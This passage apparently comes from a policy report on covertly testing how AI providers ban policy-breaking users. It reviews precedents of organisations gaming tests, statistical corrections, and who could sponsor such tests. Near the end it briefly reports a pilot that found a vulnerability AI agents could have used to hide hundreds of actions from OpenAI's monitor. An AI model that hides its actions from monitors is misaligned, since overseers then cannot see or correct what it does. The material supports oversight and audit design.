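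4. Is the request lawful, and will the findings reach someone who can fix the problem?

Researchers should go ahead only if they can answer yes to all four questions. The second question leaves out the chance that the model refuses, because testers can't rely on safeguards whose strength they don't yet know. The Linux and Zurich studies both fail the first question, because neither team had the agreement of the people its test affected.

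A tester might ask the model for a message that impersonates an invented bank. The request breaks the policy, but the message is harmless even if the model writes it. A general question about how scams work would be milder, but it wouldn't break the policy, so it couldn't test enforcement. The bank request is probably acceptable, provided testers use few enough accounts to avoid overloading reviewers and the staff learn what happened.

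A request for working steps to make a dangerous pathogen fails on the second question. A correct answer could contribute to deaths far from the test, and deleting the testers' copy wouldn't remove what they had learned. Even a small chance of compliance adds up. If each of 60 accounts had a 1% chance of getting such an answer, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

The large sample that makes the ban rate precise also makes an accident likely.

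A biological test could be acceptable if testers replace the pathogen with an imaginary organism, the provider prepares its classifiers, and a duty officer can stop a police report. Outside researchers without that help should not run the test. One objection is that this leaves enforcement least tested where failure would be worst. Providers can partly fill this gap by studying how quickly they acted on real users who asked for biological weapons, though their records omit anyone they never noticed.

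## Do tested organisations recognise and game the tests?

A covert test is accurate only if the organisation treats the testers like everyone else. It may fail to do so in four ways. Someone may warn the staff in advance, or the staff or their software may recognise the testers during the test. The organisation may also take special care over what outsiders can see, or fix only the case a tester found. Some of these distort the result even though nobody intends to cheat.

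### A warning to 388 airport officials

On 28 April 2006, TSA headquarters sent about 388 employees an email titled "Notice of Possible Security Test". It described two people who carried fake identity cards, altered the date on a boarding pass and tried to put bombs on aircraft, and it mentioned that the woman's card showed someone of a different race. The pair were government testers working through a list of 14 airports, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009). TSA recalled the email within 14 minutes, but it reached at least 187 employees, including four at airports the testers had yet to visit. Nobody at TSA told the inspector general, so the testers had no chance to change their methods.

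In testimony published by TSA (2007), the agency's head, Kip Hawley, told Congress, "There is no tip off and no cheating." He said the sender of the warning email hadn't known about the inspector general's tests. TSA later argued that airport police had spread the warning first, and that its duty officer was worried about people posing as federal employees. The DHS Office of Inspector General replied that TSA would surely have alerted the FBI and its own intelligence staff if it had suspected impostors, but it alerted neither. Clark Kent Ervin, a former inspector general, believed the email was meant to improve screeners' results, according to Government Executive's *TSA chief denies screeners tipped to security testing* (2007).

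The missing call to the FBI is good evidence that TSA knew the tests were official, but weaker evidence that anyone wanted to cheat. The inspector general didn't publish results from before and after the email, so outsiders can't tell whether the email helped any airport pass.

In June 2008 the House of Representatives debated a bill that would forbid advance notice of TSA's covert tests except to authorised officials. The bill also required a "cover team" to accompany the testers and vouch for them if someone mistook them for a threat (Congressional Record, 2008). It exempted some checkpoint tests from the cover team requirement because, Representative Dan Lungren explained, members hadn't wanted the extra people to give the tests away.

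### Guards who had seen the attack plans

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards defeated four mock attacks, although computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. The site's manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two members of the guard force had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions or their instructions to others. After watching the simulations themselves, the inspectors concluded that certain events would have let the guards identify which attack was under way, and judged the results unreliable.

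Without the prediction, four victories would probably have looked like good news. Researchers testing an AI provider could also write down the ban rate they expect, then investigate a much higher result as carefully as a much lower one. A surprising result is a reason to check who knew about the test, though it doesn't prove cheating, because the prediction may be wrong.

Current and former guards told the inspectors about cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which building the attackers would target and had replaced weaker guards with better ones. They also described guards using tape or mud to cover the sensors that register simulated gunshots. The inspectors found these accounts credible but had no documents to confirm them.

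Two employees of the guard contractor, Wackenhut, denied sharing secret information. They said training concentrated on the site's weakest points, which the tests also targeted, so a guard could mistake ordinary preparation for a tip-off. A Wackenhut executive called the findings "old news" about events that "may or may not have occurred", according to the Southeast Missourian's *Guards at nuclear weapons plant were warned of terror exercise*.

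Y-12 had another leak in 2012, which the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) traces through emails. Federal inspectors wrote a test of the guards' knowledge and sent it to a few "trusted agents", people allowed to see it in advance, to check its accuracy. One of them, at the company running the site, forwarded it to the guard contractor for comments. By the next day a guard officer was distributing it as a study aid. An inspector found a copy in a patrol car the night before the test.

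The guard contractor's staff said they hadn't meant to cheat. The inspector general doubted this, partly because the document was clearly labelled as a test. The agency responsible for the site blamed a contractor official for abusing the trusted agent's role. The inspector general thought the deeper problem was that federal officials didn't know enough about the guards' work to check the questions themselves.

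This leak began with a reasonable request for comments, so keeping the white cell small would not have prevented it. The same could happen at an AI provider, where the reviewers under test may be the people who know best whether a script breaks the usage policy. Researchers should therefore ask someone outside the enforcement team to check the script.

### Recognition by camera and by software

Staff at San Francisco airport recognised testers during the tests. Between August 2003 and May 2004, control-room employees of the screening contractor, Covenant Aviation Security, followed the testers on surveillance cameras and on foot, and sent descriptions of them to the checkpoints. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006) lists four rounds of tests in that period.

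The practice grew out of a security concern. In February 2003 a breach forced the airport to evacuate its largest terminal, at an estimated cost of $800,000, and journalists ran their own unauthorised tests later that month. TSA's local managers wanted the control room to follow a suspect from camera to camera. They denied telling anyone to broadcast testers' descriptions, but Covenant employees gave evidence that the order came from a member of TSA's management. The broadcasts stopped after a control-room employee refused to take part. Until January 2005, checkpoint supervisors were still told when a test had started.

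Volkswagen automated this kind of recognition in its diesel cars. Regulators usually test a car's emissions on rollers, where the wheels turn but nobody steers. The software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and the engine's running time to recognise the test, and switched on the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

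Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It issued a recall in December 2014, but California's regulator tested repaired cars and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015 the company admitted using the software. Its American head told Congress that a few engineers were responsible. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges.

The software could detect an official test without identifying who was testing the car, because every official test followed the same procedure. A fixed, published script for testing AI enforcement would have the same weakness, although there appears to be no public evidence that an AI provider has programmed its systems to recognise covert testers.

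### Cleaning up what regulators can see

Meta lets anyone search the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram through its Ad Library. In 2024 the company realised that Japanese regulators were using these searches to judge how well it dealt with scams. Jeff Horwitz described Meta's response in a Reuters article of 31 December 2025, which was based on internal documents and reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used to find scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists".

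After a few months, the staff found no scam advertisements for four days in a row, and a Japanese legislator publicly welcomed the improvement. Meta then used the method in other markets, including the US, Europe, India and Brazil.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said it was disingenuous to call this misleading, because the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He also said that fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platforms.

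Stone is right that each deletion protected users, but the searches no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere on the platforms. Suppose a platform carries 100,000 scam advertisements and the regulators' searches return 2,000 of them. If staff delete only those 2,000, regulators who repeat the searches will see no scams, although 98,000 remain.

Meta also had its systems recheck every advertisement that appeared in a new search. A researcher who searched the library to measure scams would therefore help remove some of them, and a second search could show an improvement that the first had caused.

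An AI provider could similarly focus on improving its refusals and neglect bans, because outsiders can see refusals most easily. It could also respond faster to reports from well-known researchers than to reports from anyone else.

### Repairs that stop at the reported case

There is less evidence that organisations deliberately fix only the tested case. Meta employees compiled weekly reports on the advertiser with the most scam complaints. Reuters checked five accounts named in one of them and found two still active more than six months later. Meta removed both after Reuters asked about them, according to the articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. As with TikTok, which removed only the posts researchers had shared, the removals don't show how Meta handles accounts that nobody reported.

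Repairs can also be limited to one country. When Taiwan forced Meta to verify advertisers' identities, scam advertisements there fell, but Meta found that its system showed the blocked advertisements more often in other countries. A repeat test in Taiwan would have shown the improvement but missed the harm that had moved elsewhere. So after a provider repairs a weakness in one language or type of account, researchers should also test others.

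### How often do doctors recognise a fake patient?

Medical researchers have measured how often doctors recognise trained actors sent to them as unannounced patients, by later asking the doctors whether they suspected anyone. Franz and colleagues (2006) analysed 298 visits to 152 American doctors by actors portraying symptoms of depression or stress. The doctors clearly identified the actor in 5% of visits and had at least some suspicion in about 24%. In about 13%, they recognised the actor before or during the visit, when recognition could still affect the treatment.

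The doctors rarely thought their suspicions had changed how they treated the patient. But they referred actors they strongly suspected to mental health specialists more often, so their impressions of their own behaviour were unreliable.

Researchers can leave out the recognised visits or analyse the results both with and without them. Leaving them out can bias the results, because thorough doctors may both give better care and more often notice that a patient's story doesn't fit. Similarly, careful reviewers at an AI provider might be more likely both to ban a test account and to realise that it is a test.

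### How recognition changes the ban rate

Let s be the share of test accounts the provider recognises, g the ban rate for those accounts, and u the ban rate for the rest. The measured ban rate is

measured rate = s·g + (1 − s)·u

If the provider recognises 20% of the accounts and always bans them, and bans 30% of the others, the measured rate is

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 30% = 44%

With 100 accounts, that means 20 recognised accounts and 24 others lose access. The true ban rate is 30% if the provider, unaware of the test, would have banned the recognised accounts as often as the rest. It is 24% if the provider would have banned none of them, and 44% if it would have banned them all anyway. Researchers who know which accounts the provider recognised can report this range.

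A larger sample doesn't correct this bias. Using 1,000 independent accounts would only narrow the margin of error around the 44% to about 3 points.

Recognition can also lower the measured rate. If reviewers realise an account belongs to a researcher and leave it alone, the measured rate in this example falls to 0.8 × 30% = 24%.

### When testers look alike

Test accounts on an AI service may share features that real violators lack. They may all follow one script, open in the same week and be active during office hours. Their requests may also sound artificial, as if written by someone working through the usage policy clause by clause rather than trying to commit fraud.

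This can distort the result even when the provider is honest. A system that looks for groups of similar accounts may catch the testers because they resemble one another, and miss a fraudster who works alone. The test would measure how well the provider catches groups, even if the researchers meant to study individuals. The Wackenhut employees' account of training at Y-12 describes a related problem. Guards who honestly practise for the most likely attacks will do better in tests of those attacks than in tests of other attacks.

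Researchers can measure how a shared script affects ban rates by randomly giving half of the operators the same script and the other half individual scripts of equal seriousness. Suppose the provider bans 30 of 50 accounts with the shared script (60%) and 10 of 50 with individual scripts (20%). The combined rate is 40%, but 20% is the better estimate for people acting alone, and 60% may be closer to the true rate for an organised group.

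### Which remedies work?

Random timing makes tests harder to prepare for. A provider that knows tests always take place in March can add reviewers that month. If a test might come in any week, the provider has to maintain the same effort all year, which would also protect real customers. Wackenhut's managers adopted a similar idea after learning that guards on standby had joined earlier exercises. They recorded where everyone was at a given moment and started the exercise from those positions. But random timing doesn't stop staff from recognising testers once a test has begun, as staff did in San Francisco.

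Using several independent teams helps researchers detect whether a provider has recognised a test. If three teams test equally serious violations and the provider bans 70% of one team's accounts but only 30% of the others', researchers should check whether the first team's plans leaked or its accounts were unusually easy to identify. Adding teams also raises the chance of a leak. If each of the three has a 20% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, while the chance that all three are is under 1%. The comparison only works if the teams don't share scripts or staff, because one leak could otherwise expose them all.

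Researchers should also ask the provider which accounts it suspected, before telling it which ones belonged to the test. People who already know the answer may convince themselves that they had noticed. One way to avoid this is to give reviewers a mixed list of test and real accounts. Suppose they say they suspected 12 of 60 test accounts and 8 of 60 real ones. They picked out 20% of the tests, but they also wrongly suspected 13% of the real customers, so some of the 12 were probably lucky guesses. If h is the share of test accounts they suspected and f the share of real ones, a simple correction gives

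recognised share = (h − f)/(1 − f) = (0.20 − 0.133)/(1 − 0.133) ≈ 8%

Notes that reviewers made during the test are better evidence of whether they recognised it than their later memories. Neither would expose a provider that deliberately identified testers and hid that it had done so.

Testers can find signs that a provider recognises test accounts, without its admission, by comparing them with real cases, much as ordinary driving exposed Volkswagen's software. Suppose victims' complaints later identify 50 real scam accounts from the test period, and the provider had banned 15 of them (30%) within seven days of their first violation, compared with 44% of the test accounts. The provider may have recognised the test accounts, or real fraudsters may have been more careful than the testers. Complaints also tend to involve accounts that lasted long enough to find a victim, so the 30% probably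 understates the ban rate for real scam accounts. A trend over several rounds of testing would be more informative. If the ban rate for test accounts rises each time while the rate for real cases stays the same, the provider is probably getting better at catching testers but not fraudsters.

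## Who could authorise covert tests of AI providers?

Random timing and independent teams only help if someone commissions the tests. The sponsor also needs to see the provider's records, report honestly and get weaknesses fixed. The four likely sponsors have different strengths:

| Sponsor | Permission to break the provider's rules | Access to records | Independence from the provider | Power to compel a fix |
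|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's leadership | Complete, for its own rules | Complete | Weak | Strong, if it wants to use it |
| A contracted outside evaluator | Whatever the contract grants | Whatever the contract grants | Depends on funding and the right to publish | Usually none |
| A public authority | Depends on its legal powers | Can often demand records | Strong | Orders, fines or lawsuits, often slow |
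| Journalists or campaign groups | None | Only what a customer sees | Strong | Publicity |

A provider's leadership could start soonest, because it needs nobody else's permission for most of the test. But it could also suppress an embarrassing result. Journalists are harder to silence, but they have to accept the legal risks of testing without permission.

### What EU officials can do under a cover identity

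EU law already lets some officials pose as customers. Article 14 of Regulation 2019/1020, which governs checks on products, lets national authorities acquire samples under a cover identity, then inspect and reverse-engineer them to look for breaches. Article 74 of the AI Act applies that regulation to AI systems and lets authorities use the sampling power remotely. An official could therefore probably open a chatbot account under an invented name and treat it as a sample.

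It is less clear what breach the official would be looking for. The AI Act doesn't expressly require a general-purpose chatbot's provider to ban customers who ask for scam messages. The closest duty is in Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. A provider that relies on ineffective bans to control such a risk might be breaching that duty.

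However, Article 55 concerns the model, and the AI Act has a separate procedure for evaluating models in Article 92. It lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough to show it. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access through an API or to the source code. It must give its purpose and reasons in the request, so the provider knows about the evaluation. Testers who use that access are in the same position as a sanctioned red team.

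The power to use a cover identity therefore applies to the chatbot, while the most relevant duty applies to the model behind it. Article 75 partly closes this gap by giving the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems built by the same company as their model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. The office could perhaps use a covert sample to decide whether to open a formal evaluation. After that evaluation, the Commission can require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk or restrict the model, and it can fine providers that don't comply. There appears to be no public example of officials using these powers to test bans.

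Consumer law gives authorities a more direct way to obtain a test account. Regulation 2017/2394 lets consumer authorities make test purchases of goods or services, under a cover identity where necessary. A paid chatbot subscription is clearly a service, but a free account may not count as a purchase. The authority must be looking for a breach of one of the EU consumer laws listed in the regulation, such as the ban on misleading commercial practices. If a provider advertised that it removes fraudsters within a week, officials could use test accounts to check the claim. It would be harder to use this power against a provider that made no claims about its enforcement.

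### New Mexico's decoy accounts

New Mexico used a similar legal argument against Meta. According to TheBlaze, state investigators created four accounts in 2023 for fictional children aged 14 or younger, using AI-generated pictures. The accounts received sexual images and offers of six-figure sums to appear in pornographic films. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* that the investigators said no algorithm or safety system flagged the contact.

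The state sued in December 2023, accusing Meta of misleading the public about safety. Meta deactivated the investigators' accounts a day later, according to RNA News' *New Mexico attorney general asks judge to stop Meta*, and the state asked a judge to make the company preserve the evidence. As with Midjourney's bans, a deactivation after the testers have gone public isn't evidence that the provider had detected the test. Testers should save their own records before they reveal a test, because the provider controls the accounts.

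A public authority can act on what its decoys find in ways that a campaign group can't. For example, Fortune (2024) reports that an undercover operation with decoy accounts led to charges against three men accused of soliciting sex with children.

Meta denied the state's claims and called the prosecutors' approach "sensationalist", according to Inquirer Plus. At trial, it argued that it had disclosed the risks and deceived nobody, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial*. Four decoy accounts can't show how often Meta fails to protect children, but the state didn't need them to provide a failure rate.

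In March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains that the jury had to count violations by estimating how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been. The decoys helped to start the case, but the evidence for the number of violations came from other sources.

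In August, after a second trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. He ordered it to pay another $567 million and change its platforms for five years. Several of his orders concern enforcement:

- Meta must disable all accounts of an adult who sexually exploits a child, and use its most advanced matching tools to stop that person from opening new ones.
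- A human must review reports of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours.
- Meta must prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised interactions with users under 18 in the state.

Biedscheid dismissed Meta's surprise that people hadn't used its chatbots as instructed, writing that malicious and mischievous use was to be expected. He would probably have little sympathy for an AI provider that called a covert test unrealistic because its terms forbid the tester's behaviour.

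The state asked the court to reinstate its undercover accounts and appoint a child safety monitor at Meta's expense, according to Gioino. Biedscheid declined to appoint the monitor because he found the proposed standards vague, and the judgment doesn't order Meta to restore the accounts. Instead, Meta must file public progress reports twice a year, and the state can return to court if the company misses a requirement. The state may delegate its review to other agencies or outside experts.

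One requirement shows why self-reporting may not be enough. Meta must improve its detection rate for new child sexual abuse material by at least 5% over the five years. The 5% could be relative or in percentage points, so a starting rate of 60%, for example, might have to rise to 63% or to 65%. More importantly, Meta can't count the material it misses, and the judgment doesn't specify how to estimate it.

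The original decoys couldn't test the new ban on returning offenders either, because they posed as potential victims. Someone would have to pose as an offender, and the law would limit what they could request.

The case also shows how slowly a lawsuit can produce a fix. The judgment came two years and eight months after the complaint, and Meta plans to appeal. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Raúl Torrez, as saying the appeal could take "months, if not years". If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during the appeal. The judgment also binds only Meta, and Biedscheid declined to order some changes partly because they would have put Meta at a disadvantage to rivals. A regulator with power over the whole industry would not have that problem.

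### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

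This is probably the closest existing arrangement to what a covert test needs. METR's staff could join the white cell, agree the script with one senior executive and report the result even if it embarrassed Anthropic. Their access excludes customer data, so they would need summary figures from the company to compare their test accounts with real violators. They could study the records of their own test accounts if Anthropic agreed. The reported terms don't mention unannounced tests, so METR would need to negotiate permission for one.

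Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need permission to publish. The consulting company Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a possible conflict of interest. Anthropic pays for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator with a larger contract at stake has more to lose from a harsh report, though paying for a test doesn't prove that its result is biased.

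OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The first assessments concern models during training and internal use. Apollo, for example, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, not whether OpenAI bans fraudsters. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had promised.

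Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In an enforcement test, this rule could prevent testers from publishing a reviewer's explanation of why a flagged account stayed open, which may be the most useful thing they learn.

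In an earlier pilot in July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. A contract for covert tests should include a retest so that the evaluator can check the provider's fixes.

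Employees who help evaluators may also need protection. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, members of a white cell should have written permission to share what the test requires.

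### Do audits allow surprise tests?

In the White House accord of September 2026, large AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and Formosa Deportiva reports that the auditors' funding, access and reporting arrangements remained unsettled. A company could let its auditor run covert tests under the accord, but no reported term requires it to.

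Illinois plans to go further by requiring audits of large AI developers from 2028. Even a compulsory audit doesn't automatically include surprise tests, because an auditor can check written procedures and interview staff without opening an account. For an audit to cover enforcement as customers experience it, the law, its regulations or the audit contract would have to allow cover identities and keep the test dates secret from the staff being tested. It would also have to specify who can order fixes.

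The New Mexico judgment contains a useful model for choosing testers. It requires Meta to keep its data tools open to researchers, and university oversight boards, not Meta, decide who is qualified and which methods are ethical. An audit law could similarly let an independent body approve covert testers. The provider would still know tests were possible, but it couldn't reject a tester for being too critical.

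### Who should see the results?

Companies have a reason to fix an enforcement problem if customers, journalists and regulators can see it. Public results also let customers compare providers, which the companies' own statistics often don't allow. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness in the New Mexico case, testified that Meta's enforcement reports measure its ability to detect problems, not how common they are. The First Judicial District Court found that the reports were not enough to inform the public of the risks to young users.

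The argument against publishing a table of ban rates is that fraudsters could also use it to choose a provider. This concern is strongest while the weakness remains unfixed and when a single success could do great harm. It is weaker for common fraud, because fraudsters can find the most lenient service themselves by trying several. Secrecy can also protect the provider more than the public, as classifying the airport results may have done.

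Testers and auditors elsewhere have found several compromises:

| Compromise | Example | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The 90-day confidentiality period that Longpre and colleagues propose | Timely warning |
| Names replaced by letters | GAO's test of four AI platforms | The ability to choose a safer provider |
| Combined results | State-level failure rates for tobacco shops | The results for each shop |
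| Private report with a public summary | METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI | Much of the evidence |
| Redactions that the evaluator can criticise | METR's agreement with Anthropic | The redacted details |

Combining providers' results can hide the worst enforcement failures. If three providers ban 80% of violating test accounts and a fourth bans 20%, the average is 65%. Customers of the fourth would not learn from this figure that its enforcement is weak, and its managers would feel little pressure to improve it. Publishing all four rates without names would at least show that one provider is far behind, though customers of the other three might worry unnecessarily.

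In METR and Redwood's pilot, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. Readers of a summary therefore can't tell whether a redaction removed a minor detail or an important conclusion. The later agreements with METR and Apollo are better on this point because they let both evaluators discuss the effect of redactions without revealing what was removed.

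For most covert tests, publishing named results after a fixed delay would be a reasonable compromise. The sponsor could give the provider 90 days to fix a weakness, retest it, and then publish the provider's name, the number of accounts, the ban rates before and after, and the retest date, but not the scripts. If the provider hadn't fixed a weakness that could contribute to mass deaths, the sponsor should tell a public authority and delay that result further. For ordinary fraud, it should publish on the agreed date even if the fix has failed, because providers would have less reason to finish a fix if delaying it also delayed publication.
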